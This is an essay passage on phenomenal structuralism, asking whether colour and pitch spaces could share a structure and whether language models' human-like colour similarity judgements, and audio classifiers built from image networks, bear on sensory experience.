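Clark's method identifies a sense by the overall structure of similarities among its experiences, which works only if no two senses share the same structure. If sight and hearing did share one, a structuralist would have to say that seeing feels like hearing, or admit that experiences differ in some way that their relations do not capture. A fair test needs more than three colours and three sounds, because it is easy to find matching sets that small.

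### Twelve hues and twelve notes

Hues form a ring, running from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. Musical notes form a ring too, because notes an octave apart sound so alike that musicians give them the same name. Western music has 12 of these names, called pitch classes, and each covers one note in every octave. Suppose we space 12 hues evenly around a circle of radius 1, do the same with the 12 pitch classes on another circle, and let the straight-line distance between two points on a circle represent how different they are. Points *k* steps apart are then at a distance of 2 sin(15° × *k*).

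| Steps apart | Distance | Two hues | Two pitch classes |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | red and reddish orange | C and C♯ |
| 3 | 1.41 | red and yellow | C and D♯ |
| 6 | 2.00 | red and green | C and F♯ |

There are 479,001,600 ways to pair the hues with the pitch classes, and 24 of them preserve every distance. In such a pairing, red can go with any of the 12 pitch classes. Reddish orange must then go with one of that pitch class's two neighbours, and that choice determines the rest, which gives 12 × 2 = 24. Without the labels, we could not tell from the distances which ring contained the colours, or which point on it was red.

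The ring is therefore too regular for structuralism. Kleiner (2024) points out in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* that relations can determine what each quality is only if every quality has a position of its own. In that case, any rearrangement that moves a quality changes some of the relations, but the ring of hues can be rearranged in 23 ways that preserve them all.

### Fading to grey and climbing the octaves

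Colours also vary in saturation, or vividness, and in lightness. As saturation falls, every hue fades towards the same grey, so grey belongs at the centre of the circle, with lighter circles stacked above and darker ones below. Pitches vary in height as well as in pitch class. Going up twelve semitones (the steps between neighbouring notes) from C leads to a higher C, not back to the same one, so the ring becomes a helix, like a spiral staircase. If each turn of the helix rises by 1, the distance between notes *n* semitones apart is √(4 sin²(15° × *n*) + (*n*/12)²).

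| Pair | Distance |
|---|---:|
| red and green, fully saturated | 2.00 |
| red and green, half saturated | 1.00 |
| red and green, with no saturation left | 0.00 |
| C and the F♯ above it, in any octave | 2.06 |
| C and the next C up | 1.00 |
| C and the C three octaves up | 3.00 |

None of the 24 matchings between hues and notes still works once we include less vivid colours and other octaves. Red and green get closer together as they become less vivid, but C and F♯ are the same distance apart in every octave. Grey is at a distance of 1 from all 12 vivid hues of the same lightness, whereas no note on the helix is equally far from more than two others.

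But the result depends on the choice of sounds. Artificial tones that combine many octaves at once have a clear pitch class but no clear height, which would close the ring again. Mixing in more and more hiss would turn them all into the same hiss, much as all hues fade to grey. Loudness could take the place of lightness. These sounds might form a solid quite like the colour solid, so a structuralist cannot rely on the helix to distinguish the two senses.

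Some colours also look like mixtures of others, a relation that these sounds probably lack. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but one shade of red has no trace of any other hue. The psychologist Stephen Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, counts four unmixed hues: red, yellow, green and blue. F♯ does not sound like a mixture of F and G, and no four pitch classes seem purer than the rest. If we include mixture among the relations, even the simple rings no longer match.

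Measured colour space is also much less regular than a stack of circles. Palmer describes it as a lopsided spindle, because the most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues. Kleiner regards the CIELAB space as the closest approximation to the colours people experience, and it is so uneven that it may have fewer symmetries than philosophers usually assume. This irregularity helps structuralists within sight, because it limits the ways to swap colours without disturbing their relations. Palmer finds at most three. It also makes an exact match with hearing very unlikely, because the space of sounds would need the same irregularities in the same places.

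But requiring an exact match would be too strict. People with normal colour vision choose different greens as pure, which suggests that their colour spaces differ slightly, yet all of them can see. A structuralist therefore has to allow some mismatch within a sense and explain why a mismatch between senses matters more. Human sight and hearing probably differ enough to make this easy. It would be harder with an imaginary kind of hearing designed to match sight.

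### A visual field made of sounds

The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) considers such a case in *Phenomenal Structuralism*. For simplicity, he treats experience as only a flat visual field with a colour at every place. Two numbers give the horizontal and vertical position of a place, and three give its colour on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. All five numbers belong to *A*, the set of numbers between −1 and 1. A whole visual experience is then a function from *A*² to *A*³, a rule that assigns three colour coordinates to each pair of place coordinates. For example, *f*(−0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0, 0.2) might mean a fairly bright red halfway towards the upper left corner.

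The function does not mention colour. Chalmers suggests there could perhaps be an experience in which auditory qualities spread over a two-dimensional field in the same way, for example with a certain pitch, loudness and hissiness at each place. People cannot hear a separate sound at each of thousands of neighbouring places, but if such an experience is possible, the same function could describe it.

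A structuralist has to say more about the five dimensions for the function to describe seeing. Chalmers compares three ways of doing so.

| Specification | What it says about the dimensions | What it seems to leave open | Cost to a structuralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | they are dimensions of experience | whether the qualities are colours or sounds | must deny that this is a further question |
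| Intermediate | three are dimensions of colour and two of space | which colour is which | "colour" is not a structural notion |
| Strong | they are redness, blueness, brightness, left–right and up–down | little or nothing | the description is hardly structural any more |

The intermediate specification excludes sounds only by using the word "colour", so it assumes the difference between seeing and hearing that the structuralist set out to explain. The strong specification assumes even more, because nobody could understand it without already knowing what redness is like. Chalmers thinks a consistent structuralist should choose the weak specification and insist that it leaves nothing out. On this view, a field of colours and a field of sounds that fit the same function would have to feel the same.

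Chalmers rejects structuralism, partly because of Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary could learn every mathematical fact about someone's experience of a rose without knowing what it is like to see one. The argument applies at least as well to whole senses, since a scientist who had only ever heard sounds could study Chalmers's function without discovering that it described colours. Kleiner suggests that if structure is enough to identify an experience, Mary might use her knowledge of neuroscience to create the structure of red in her own experience. She would then know what red is like, but only by having the experience, which supports Chalmers's claim that the description alone could not tell her.

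Palmer thinks experiments have a similar limit. Behaviour can reveal how a person's experiences are related but not what they are in themselves, so any experiences with the same relations could take the place of colours. Someone with a field of sounds instead of colours would sort paint samples just as other people do. To get further, Palmer proposes changing one person's nervous system and asking whether their experience has changed. Suppose surgeons could replace someone's field of colours with a matching field of sounds. If the person remembered the colours, they could surely report the difference. But they would now be able to compare remembered colours with present sounds, so a structuralist could say that the structure of their experience had changed too.

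### Links to the rest of the mind

Structuralists can reply that colours are related to much more than other colours, which is a better reply than insisting that a field of sounds is impossible. A coloured patch shifts when the eyes move, its outline indicates what the object will feel like, and if it is bright enough it hurts. Sounds continue when the eyes close, and a melody can only be heard over time. Even if colours and sounds formed solids of the same shape, no two human senses would share all their links with space, movement, feelings and the other senses. On this view, an experience is visual because of its place in the whole structure of a person's possible experiences.

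Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, provides some of what the reply needs. He holds that an experience's place in a structure completely determines its specific character, but he usually means the structure of a single sense. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* likewise describes how researchers define the redness of red by its relations to other colours. Such a definition cannot exclude a matching space of sounds. But Lyre also describes "sensory intersections", where one thing affects two senses. A black surface in the sun looks black and feels hot, and people can both hear a deep bass note and feel it in the stomach. Lyre uses these overlaps to explain how brain states come to represent the outside world. A structuralist could also use them to separate the senses, because the feeling in the stomach goes with low notes and not with dark colours.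 Such links would make the combined structure asymmetrical, as in Lyre's example of three objects that each have a unique position because the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5 metres.

In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea distinguish two views of how much of the structure affects an experience. On the first, people experience relations only among qualities that are present, such as the contrast between a red cup and a green table. On the second, the whole structure affects every experience in it. They compare this with the dot on a phone's map, which represents the user's position relative to every other place on the map, so the same dot would have a different content on a larger map.

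This second view seems to be what the structuralist needs, but the whole structure it refers to is only one quality space, such as the space of colours. Fleming and Shea think that different kinds of experience, such as colour and size, probably belong to separate spaces. If colours and sounds had separate spaces of the same shape, a point in one would convey exactly what the corresponding point in the other did. A structuralist therefore has to join the two spaces, and similarity alone may not be enough to do that.

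Paßler and Doerig argue that the computational context of neural activity determines what its dimensions are, and therefore what the person experiences. If they are right, the same pattern of activity could support a colour in one system and a sound in another, because the rest of each system uses it differently. Proponents of integrated information theory, who also claim that quality is structure, look for the difference between seeing and hearing within a single experience. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) attribute the extent of visual space to grids of undirected connections and the flow of time to directed ones, like those in early auditory cortex.

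Sight and touch share part of their structure, since both reveal whether an object is a cube or a sphere. But as Weger (2024) points out in *Representationalism and Molyneux's question*, seeing a cube does not feel like touching one. If a shared structure of shapes were enough to make two experiences alike, these should feel the same. Structuralists therefore need the wider structure to explain this everyday case as well as Chalmers's imaginary one.

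The wider structure creates its own difficulties. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Lyre, Sascha Fink and Lukas Kob accept that identifying experiences by their structure leads to holism, the view that the character of each experience depends on the others. If the structure includes the whole mind, anyone who permanently lost their sense of smell would then see slightly different colours, which is hard to believe. And because no two people have exactly the same range of possible experiences, no two would have the same experience of red.

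*Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* describes a similar objection to holism about the meaning of neural patterns. It answers that researchers can use relations to identify experiences without a strong theory of what they are. This is sensible advice for running experiments, but following it means giving up the claim that structure explains why seeing differs from hearing.

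The links between senses may also take time to form. The philosopher William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind, who knew cubes and spheres by touch, could tell them apart on first seeing them. On Weger's view, the answer depends on whether the connection between the quality spaces of sight and touch is innate or learned. If it is learned, a newborn's sight lacks some of the links that are supposed to make it visual.

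### A being with only one sense

Suppose a being experiences only Chalmers's field of colours. It has no other senses, cannot move and has no feelings about what it experiences. A second being experiences only a field of sounds that fits the same function. Neither field has links to anything else, so the structure of each field is the whole structure of that being's mind, and the two structures match. Chalmers could say that one being sees and the other hears, but a structuralist has to say that they have the same kind of experience and that calling one colours and the other sounds is a mistake.

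This sounds more absurd than it is because, when people imagine the first being, they picture having its visual field themselves and bring along everything colours are connected with in their own lives. Fleming and Shea point out that, on the whole-structure view, if one flash of light were all a creature could ever experience, the flash would not look any particular colour to it. If that is believable, perhaps a being with one sense has an experience that is neither visual nor auditory.

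The result is harder to accept if we start with a complete mind. Suppose someone looking at a painting permanently lost their hearing, then their sense of touch, then the ability to move, until only the field of colours remained. Suppose someone else, with a matching field of sounds, lost everything else in the same way. According to the structuralist, their experiences start as different kinds and end as the same kind, even though the relations among the colours and among the sounds have not changed. An hour in a dark, silent room could not test this, because the structure consists of relations among possible experiences, and a short rest from the other senses leaves those experiences possible.

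Hurley and Noë would presumably expect the loss of movement to matter most. If both beings could turn their heads and approach things, and their fields changed just as a visual field does, the sensorimotor account seems to imply that experiencing the field of sounds would be like seeing. As with the tactile camera, this conclusion is more convincing for the spatial arrangement of the field than for the qualities within it.

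A being that experienced only the colour field and the sound field would pose a further difficulty. Exchanging every colour with its matching sound would preserve all the relations, so by Kleiner's criterion the structure could not determine which field was which. Red would still be more like green than like any sound, so the structuralist would have to say that the being had two separate fields of the same kind, much as people have two hands that feel alike. Anyone who thinks that one field could contain colours and the other sounds has to reject structuralism.

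### Newman's problem

Comparing structures makes sense only if there is some limit on what counts as a relation. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we can learn only about the structure of the physical world through perception. The mathematician Max Newman objected the following year that any collection with the right number of members can have any given structure.

We can make 12 teaspoons form the ring of hues by naming one "red", the next "reddish orange" and so on, then defining the distance between two spoons as the distance between the hues we named them after. This is valid mathematically, because a relation is just a list of which items go with which, and we can write any list we like. If the claim that 12 colour experiences form a ring means only that some such list exists, we learn from it only that there are 12 of them.

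Chalmers notes that the same construction works for his function. If any assignment of numbers between −1 and 1 counts as a dimension of experience, we can give colour coordinates to pains, smells or moods. In *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) show that a single set of qualities can have two incompatible structures. One treats every quality as separate from the others, while the other only divides them into two groups. Both satisfy the usual mathematical requirements, and neither depends on what the qualities are like.

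Newman's problem makes it too easy to match colours with sounds, because we can invent relations among sounds that copy those among colours. It also undermines the reply that no two human senses share their whole structure, because we can invent the missing links to movement, touch and pain too. Structuralists therefore need to limit which relations count as much as their opponents do.

Chalmers suggests that dimensions of experience should correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of it. How light a colour looks is a plausible example, but the number of the spoon we assigned to it is not. This blocks the trick, but a structuralist now has to know which relations people really experience, which is more than bare structure but much less than knowing what red is like.

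Lyre builds on Russell's reply to Newman, in a letter, that people are directly aware of some relations in space and time. Two successive touches at different places on the arm activate different nerve fibres at different times, so the brain's activity keeps some of their order. This could explain how the brain represents where and when things happen. Similarity among colours is not a relation in space or time, so Lyre relies on the overlaps between the senses to extend the solution to the rest of perception.

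In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner proposes a different test, which involves changing the experience. A relation belongs to experience only if some experienced feature stays the same whenever a change preserves the relation, and changes whenever it doesn't. If every hue in a scene moved one step round the ring, the distances between hues would stay the same, and so should the experienced pattern of similarities. If only red and yellow swapped places, some distances would change, and the pattern should change too. An invented relation would normally have no experienced feature that corresponded to it in this way.

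Kleiner acknowledges a weakness in this test. If a structure is so irregular that no rearrangement preserves it, none will preserve it after more relations are added either, so the test cannot distinguish the original structure from the enlarged one. This is awkward for structuralists because, by Kleiner's criterion, their view can be true only of structures that irregular. The irregularity that gives each colour its own position also makes it harder to establish which relations are real.

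People can often avoid Newman's problem by pointing. They can hold up a tomato and an orange and say that the relation they mean is how similar the two colours look. Kleiner argues that pointing is not possible with systems that have no suitable language or, like language models, do not use language as people do. Researchers can then describe the structure only in the abstract, so Newman's problem applies in full. If they found the ring of hues inside a machine, they would at least need evidence that the machine uses the distances between the states in the ring, since an outsider could calculate distances between any 12 of its states.

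## Language models that reproduce the structure of colour and pitch from text

Researchers have found that language models, which are programs trained to continue text, give answers about colour that arrange the hues in a ring. A looser version of the ring appears in the models' internal states. Nobody knows whether these models have any experience. Many people blind from birth know how colours are related without ever having seen one, so even if a model did have experience, the ring might not be a reason to think that some of its states were like seeing.

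### Rating tones, colours and tastes from descriptions

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were. The models received only text. Each colour, for example, was a hex code, six characters that specify amounts of red, green and blue. Every prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers for each pair. Four of the six sets of stimuli, which the paper calls modalities, belong to hearing. These are the highest correlations with human data that the paper reports.

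| Stimuli | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| 25 tones across two octaves | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| 8 tones of different loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| 16 consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| 10 tastes | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| 12 musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

For pitch, GPT-4 agreed with people about as closely as people agree with one another. When Marjieh and colleagues split their participants in half, the two halves' pitch ratings correlated at 0.90. For consonants the halves correlated at only 0.46, so GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 with people's ratings is high relative to the agreement between people. The researchers collected the pitch and consonant ratings themselves, so the models could not have memorised them.

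The ratings also reproduced the structure of pitch and colour. The models generally rated notes as less alike the farther apart they were, but similarity jumped at exactly 12 semitones, or one octave, and a map of GPT-3's ratings was a helix that turned once per octave. A map of GPT-4's colour ratings was a ring. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, its answers mentioned octaves and frequency ratios for tones, and hue and brightness for colours. People have written all of this down many times, so a reader who had never heard a note could learn that notes an octave apart sound alike. Judging loudness may have required even less knowledge, since comparing decibel levels would presumably show which tones were easiest to confuse.

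GPT-4 also sorted the same colour codes differently in Russian and in English. In Russian it used separate words for darker and lighter blues, as Russian speakers do. But it overused some names. "Turquoise" was its usual choice for 46 of 330 colours, compared with 15 for people.

GPT-4 improved on the earlier models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. Its training may have included images, but if these had taught it about colour directly, colour should have improved most. Marjieh and colleagues therefore credit better training on text. Later comparisons also suggest that images help less than one might expect. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), BERT, an older model trained only on text, had the best overall score on a test of sensory words, 72%.

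These models are now several generations old, and today's leading models take images as well as text. Whether a model works from text alone now depends on how its developers trained it or what a researcher puts in the prompt.

### Matching 93 colours without their labels

To compute a correlation, researchers must already know which of the model's colours corresponds to which of the participants'. The correlation can also be high when the two sets of ratings agree only roughly, for instance that reds are unlike greens. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter test, which removed the labels and searched for the pairing that best preserved the distances between colours. With 93 colours, there are about 10^144 possible pairings.

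The algorithm gives each possible match between a person's colour *i* and a model's colour *k* a weight Γ(*i*, *k*). It then adjusts the weights to make this sum, taken over all the colours, as small as possible:

Σ (*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(*k*, *l*))² × Γ(*i*, *k*) × Γ(*j*, *l*)

Here *D* is the difference between two colours according to people, and *D*′ is the difference according to the model. Matching *i* with *k* and *j* with *l* adds to the sum if the two differences are unequal. The researchers restored the labels only after finding the best weights, then counted how many colours the algorithm had matched with themselves.

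The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision. For comparison, Kawakita and colleagues also tested two standard colour spaces. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, while LAB (CIELAB) is designed so that the distance between two colours reflects how different they look.

| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
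| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | | 1.1% |

LAB's correlation is almost as high as GPT-4's, but hardly any of its colours were matched to their counterparts. GPT-4 can't simply have been calculating distances from the codes in either of these standard ways. A version of GPT-4 given patches of colour did slightly worse than the one given codes.

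This result should encourage structuralists in one respect. The algorithm could succeed only because people's ratings are irregular enough to give most colours a unique position, which an evenly spaced ring would not. But when Kawakita and colleagues tested the ratings of 257 people with red-green colour blindness, they matched only 7.5% of their colours with those of people with typical vision. If ratings revealed what experience is like, any colour experience GPT-4 had would be closer to that of people with typical vision than the experience of colour-blind people, who undoubtedly see, is.

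### The colour ring in people blind from birth

The first attempt to find the ring in blind people mostly failed. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Cooper (1992) asked people to rank pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Sighted people's rankings produced the ring. Only six participants were blind from birth, and all six gave rankings outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with colour-blind people. Their rankings grouped the colours into two clusters, one warm and one cool.

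Marmor, who had seen an early report of this experiment, ran a similar one with 16 students who had been totally blind by the age of six months (*Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, 1978). Their rankings did produce a ring, which differed from the sighted students' only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. However, the two-dimensional map accounted for only 44% of the variation in the blind students' rankings, compared with 79% for the sighted students. Marmor suggested that Shepard and Cooper might have tested too few blind people to find those who knew the ring well.

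Ten of the 16 blind students said they had not thought of a rainbow or colour wheel. Their rankings produced about as good a ring as those of the five who had, so the students were not just reciting the order of the rainbow. They said they had learned about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

Later studies also found that blind and sighted people broadly agree about colour, with particular gaps. In *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked people to match tones to named colours. Blind and sighted people both gave lighter colours higher tones. Sighted people also gave red a higher tone than green, but people blind from birth did not distinguish the two. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) describes research in which blind people varied more than sighted people in how they categorised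 colours, apparently because their experience with colour words differed. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) report that many people blind from birth associate colours with adjectives, such as red with "hot", in ways very similar to sighted people.

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has studied what blind people know about the colours of objects. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of 20 people blind from birth said that bananas were yellow, while practically all sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries to share a colour and two books not to, and they gave similar reasons. Bedny concluded that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts (National Eye Institute, *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand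 It the Same Way*, 2021).

The group has also compared blind people directly with a text-only version of GPT-4. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours objects such as a fairy-tale book or an instruction manual were likely to have. Blind people's estimates correlated with sighted people's at 0.59, while the estimates of two sighted groups correlated at 0.72. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. GPT-4 began its explanation of its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. A model that learns from sighted people's writing will tend to describe colour as they do, so its reports are poor evidence that it sees.

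### Knowing the ring without seeing colours

If a blind person can learn the colour ring through conversation, then reproducing the ring in their answers doesn't show that someone has ever experienced colour. The same must be true of a language model, which has far more text to learn from. If the model has experience at all, its answers about colour could come from something like a blind person's knowledge. It might also have visual states, but reproducing the ring is not a reason to think so.

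GPT-4 matched sighted people very precisely, whereas blind people's colour rings are loose, but this difference may depend mainly on how much each has learned. In Marmor's study, the blind group's map accounted for 83% of the variation in one blind student's rankings, close to the 87% that the sighted group's map accounted for in the best-fitting sighted student's. GPT-4 also had an easier task, because a hex code specifies a shade exactly while "purple" covers many shades.

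There is some evidence that blind people store this knowledge differently. A brain-scanning study by Caramazza and his colleagues found that people blind from birth process "red" in the same areas as "justice" (Harvard, 2019). They may also make less use of what they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Knowing that a lemon is yellow is evidently different from noticing its colour when you look at it.

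### The structuralist reply

Structuralists can accept all of this, because their claim is about relations among experiences. Judgements about stimuli are only evidence of those relations, and they can be misleading when the stimuli are just names.

Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants show most clearly that one person can have two structures, one for what they know about colours and another for how colours look to them. Their similarity rankings of colour names produced the same ring as everyone else's, but when they ranked the colours themselves, the ring collapsed along the line from red to green. A participant with no working colour receptors also came close to the normal pattern when ranking names. Structuralists can say that the structure of how colours look fixes what seeing is like, and that judgements about names reveal only the structure of what people know. Someone can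 judge that red is more like orange than green without finding that thinking about red feels more like thinking about orange than thinking about green.

This is a good reply, but structuralists then have to say what makes a state sensory without assuming that it is visual. They could appeal to fine discriminations, since people looking at colours can't tell very similar shades apart. The reds #FF0000 and #FE0000 would look the same to almost anyone, but a model can tell the codes apart by one character. If it can distinguish every code from every other, no two codes are just noticeably different, and Rosenthal's method could not connect them into a colour sense. The model's internal states might still blur similar shades together, but researchers would have to examine those states to find out.

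### Rings inside the models

Kawakita and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal states, but later researchers have mostly used models whose internal states are available. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, looked at the lists of numbers that an OpenAI text model produces for sentences containing colour names. When they reduced each list to three dimensions, the colours lay roughly on a loop, in the order of the colour wheel. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loop in a model that also takes images, with the shades called "green" bunched together.

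But Modell and colleagues also found a loop for the days of the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how text alone can produce such a loop. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies, each row then repeats the row above, shifted by one place. The main patterns in such a table are a sine wave and a cosine wave. Compressing the table to two dimensions gives month number *m* coordinates proportional to cos(30° × *m*) and sin(30° × *m*), which puts the 12 months on a circle.

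Karkada and colleagues found the months arranged in a circle in simple programs trained only on which words occur together. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the seasons. They treat the colour wheel as the same kind of concept. Nobody has a sense for months, so a ring of hues in a language model need not have anything to do with sight either.

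*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), the most detailed study of colour inside newer models, found only a weak match with colour vision. It tested five text-only models and one that also takes images. The models were given descriptions such as "dark green", and the distances between their resulting internal states were compared with distances in LAB. Most scores were between 0 and 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was best in the early layers of processing and fell by about 80% by the last. In a smaller control test, three of the five text models scored highest before any processing, when the input was still a vector for each word. Descriptions that contained a basic colour word matched LAB three to four times better than those that didn't.

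The studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with GPT-4's near-perfect matching. GPT-4 received exact colour codes, and its human-like ratings came from its answers. Loyola and colleagues' models were also much smaller, and Kawakita and colleagues' results suggest that LAB is a poor stand-in for how people judge colours. A leading model might have a more human-like internal colour space. Still, models produce their answers at the end of their processing, and by then these smaller models had lost most of the colour structure.

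Loyola and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy from one early layer of a model, despite the weak match with LAB. Similarly, Fleming and Shea report that researchers can tell which colour someone is seeing from activity in either of two brain areas, V1 and the colour area V4, but that only V4's activity has the structure of colour experience. They take this as a reason to think that V4, not V1, supports the experience. By the same reasoning, finding that a model's states carry information about colour would not be enough to show that they support colour experience.

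### Evidence that would count

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes existing proposals to compare a model's internal states with the structure of human experience. To satisfy a structuralist, the comparison would need to include fine discriminations. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) distinguishes predicting people's sensory judgements from having internal states organised like a sense. By Weber's law, the smallest difference people can detect is a fixed fraction of the stimulus, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 can just tell 200 from 204. Finding this pattern in a model's states would be suggestive but ambiguous, because efficient coding theory predicts it whenever small quantities are much more common than large ones, as they are in text.

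Researchers would also need to show that the model uses the distances. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that, for questions such as what day comes three days after Sunday, distances between a model's internal states closely track differences between its answers. For colour, researchers could move the internal state for red part of the way towards yellow and check whether the model then treated the colour as orange in every task. If it did, that would show that the model uses the ring researchers calculated from its states. It wouldn't show that the ring is sensory, because the days of the week could pass the same test.

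A better test would copy Shepard and Cooper's comparison between names and colours. If a model's states formed one structure for colour words and another, with its own blurred distinctions, for colours in its input, the second would be a candidate for a sensory structure. A text-only model can't be tested this way because it receives only names and codes. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found that prompting a text model to imagine seeing or hearing, with the cues "see" and "hear", brought its states closer to those of networks trained on images or sound. The cues change how the model processes words, but it has still received no images or sounds of the things those words describe.

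If such a model had experience, its input would therefore give structuralists little reason to expect anything like sight or hearing. Perhaps they should expect qualities that are related the way words are, with "red" close to "orange" for much the same reason that "March" is close to "April".

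## Networks that process pictures and sound with the same machinery

Engineers often build sound classifiers, programs that name what is in a recording, from networks already trained to recognise photographs. This is the closest artificial counterpart to neural rerouting, because sound enters machinery that developed while processing pictures. If such a classifier had any experience, it would be unclear whether that experience was more like seeing or hearing.

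### From sound to picture

In *AST* (2021), Gong, Chung and Glass turned an image classifier into the Audio Spectrogram Transformer. Their program measures a recording's loudness in 128 bands of pitch, 100 times a second. The result is a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, pitch rises from bottom to top and brightness indicates loudness. This reverses the vOICe's code, so a rising whistle becomes a rising line.

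The network cuts the spectrogram into overlapping squares, about 1,200 for a ten-second recording. It converts each square into a list of 768 numbers and adds a code for the square's position. Twelve layers then combine information from all the squares, and a final layer scores every possible label. Most of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, came from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

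| Part of the image classifier | What Gong and colleagues did with it |
|---|---|
| Conversion of squares into numbers | averaged the weights for red, green and blue, since a spectrogram has only one value at each point |
| Position codes for a grid of 24 by 24 squares | cut the grid to 12 rows and stretched it to 100 columns |
| Twelve layers of processing | copied them |
| Final layer, with labels for photographs | replaced it with an untrained layer for sounds |

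The copied weights are only starting values, which are then adjusted by training on labelled sounds. Averaging the three colours has the same effect as showing the image classifier a grey picture, so anything it had learned about differences in colour is of little use. The useful part of its training must mostly concern shape, texture and arrangement. The tactile camera didn't convey differences in colour either.

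### Scores with and without photographs

Gong and colleagues tested the network on AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips with 527 labels. The network would score 1 if, for every label, it ranked all the clips with that sound above all those without it.

| Clips used for training | Random starting weights | Weights from photographs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 22,000 | 0.148 | 0.347 |
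| 2 million | 0.366 | 0.459 |

Training on photographs helped most when there were few sounds to learn from. After training on photographs and only 1,600 sound recordings, the network correctly identified 88.7% of sounds in a test with 50 kinds of environmental sound.

When the researchers replaced the learned position codes with random ones, the score on the smaller set fell only from 0.347 to 0.305. The network kept about four-fifths of its advantage over random starting weights without any prior knowledge of which squares were next to each other, so its success probably doesn't depend mainly on processing the spectrogram as a scene. Squares also may not suit sound especially well. Networks with random starting weights did slightly better with narrow strips that each covered every pitch for a fiftieth of a second (0.154 against 0.143). The researchers kept the squares because no photograph-trained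 network that used such strips was available.

*CMKD* (2022) describes training first on photographs as a common technique for sound classifiers, but they can also be trained without photographs. Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021), in *Study of positional encoding approaches for Audio Spectrogram Transformers*, improved the scores of versions trained this way by changing how the network encodes position. *SSAST* (2021) proposes training the network first on unlabelled recordings, by hiding parts of the spectrogram and having it predict the missing parts. The original design is still in use, and *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a version already trained on AudioSet.

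### How far the parallel with the ferrets goes

The ferrets' auditory cortex learned to handle signals from the eye, and the classifier's picture-processing layers learned to handle sound. Some of what helps a network to recognise photographs evidently also helps it to recognise sounds, which fits Makin and Krakauer's suggestion that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations.

Unlike the ferrets' auditory cortex, which never had normal auditory circuits, the classifier's layers had finished learning from photographs before they received any sound. At the start of retraining, the network therefore processes a new input with a structure still suited to the old one, a case the ferrets could not provide. Researchers can also save a copy of the network at each stage of retraining and compare how the copies respond to the same sound.

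The two cases also differ in what comes after the rerouted layers. The ferrets' auditory cortex kept its connections to other auditory areas, and the animals still went to the side for light. Gong and colleagues replaced the image classifier's output layer, so their network could no longer choose a label for a photograph. If they had kept that layer, the network would have had to label every sound as something in a photograph, which would not have been evidence of visual experience either.

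The engineers also converted the sound into a picture before giving it to the network, while signals from the ferrets' eyes reached the auditory cortex without being converted into the form of sound. In this respect the classifier is more like a user of the vOICe than like the ferrets.

### Do pictures and words lead to the same structure?

Networks may also come to resemble each other without sharing any weights. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, with pictures and text corresponding to different shadows of the same reality.

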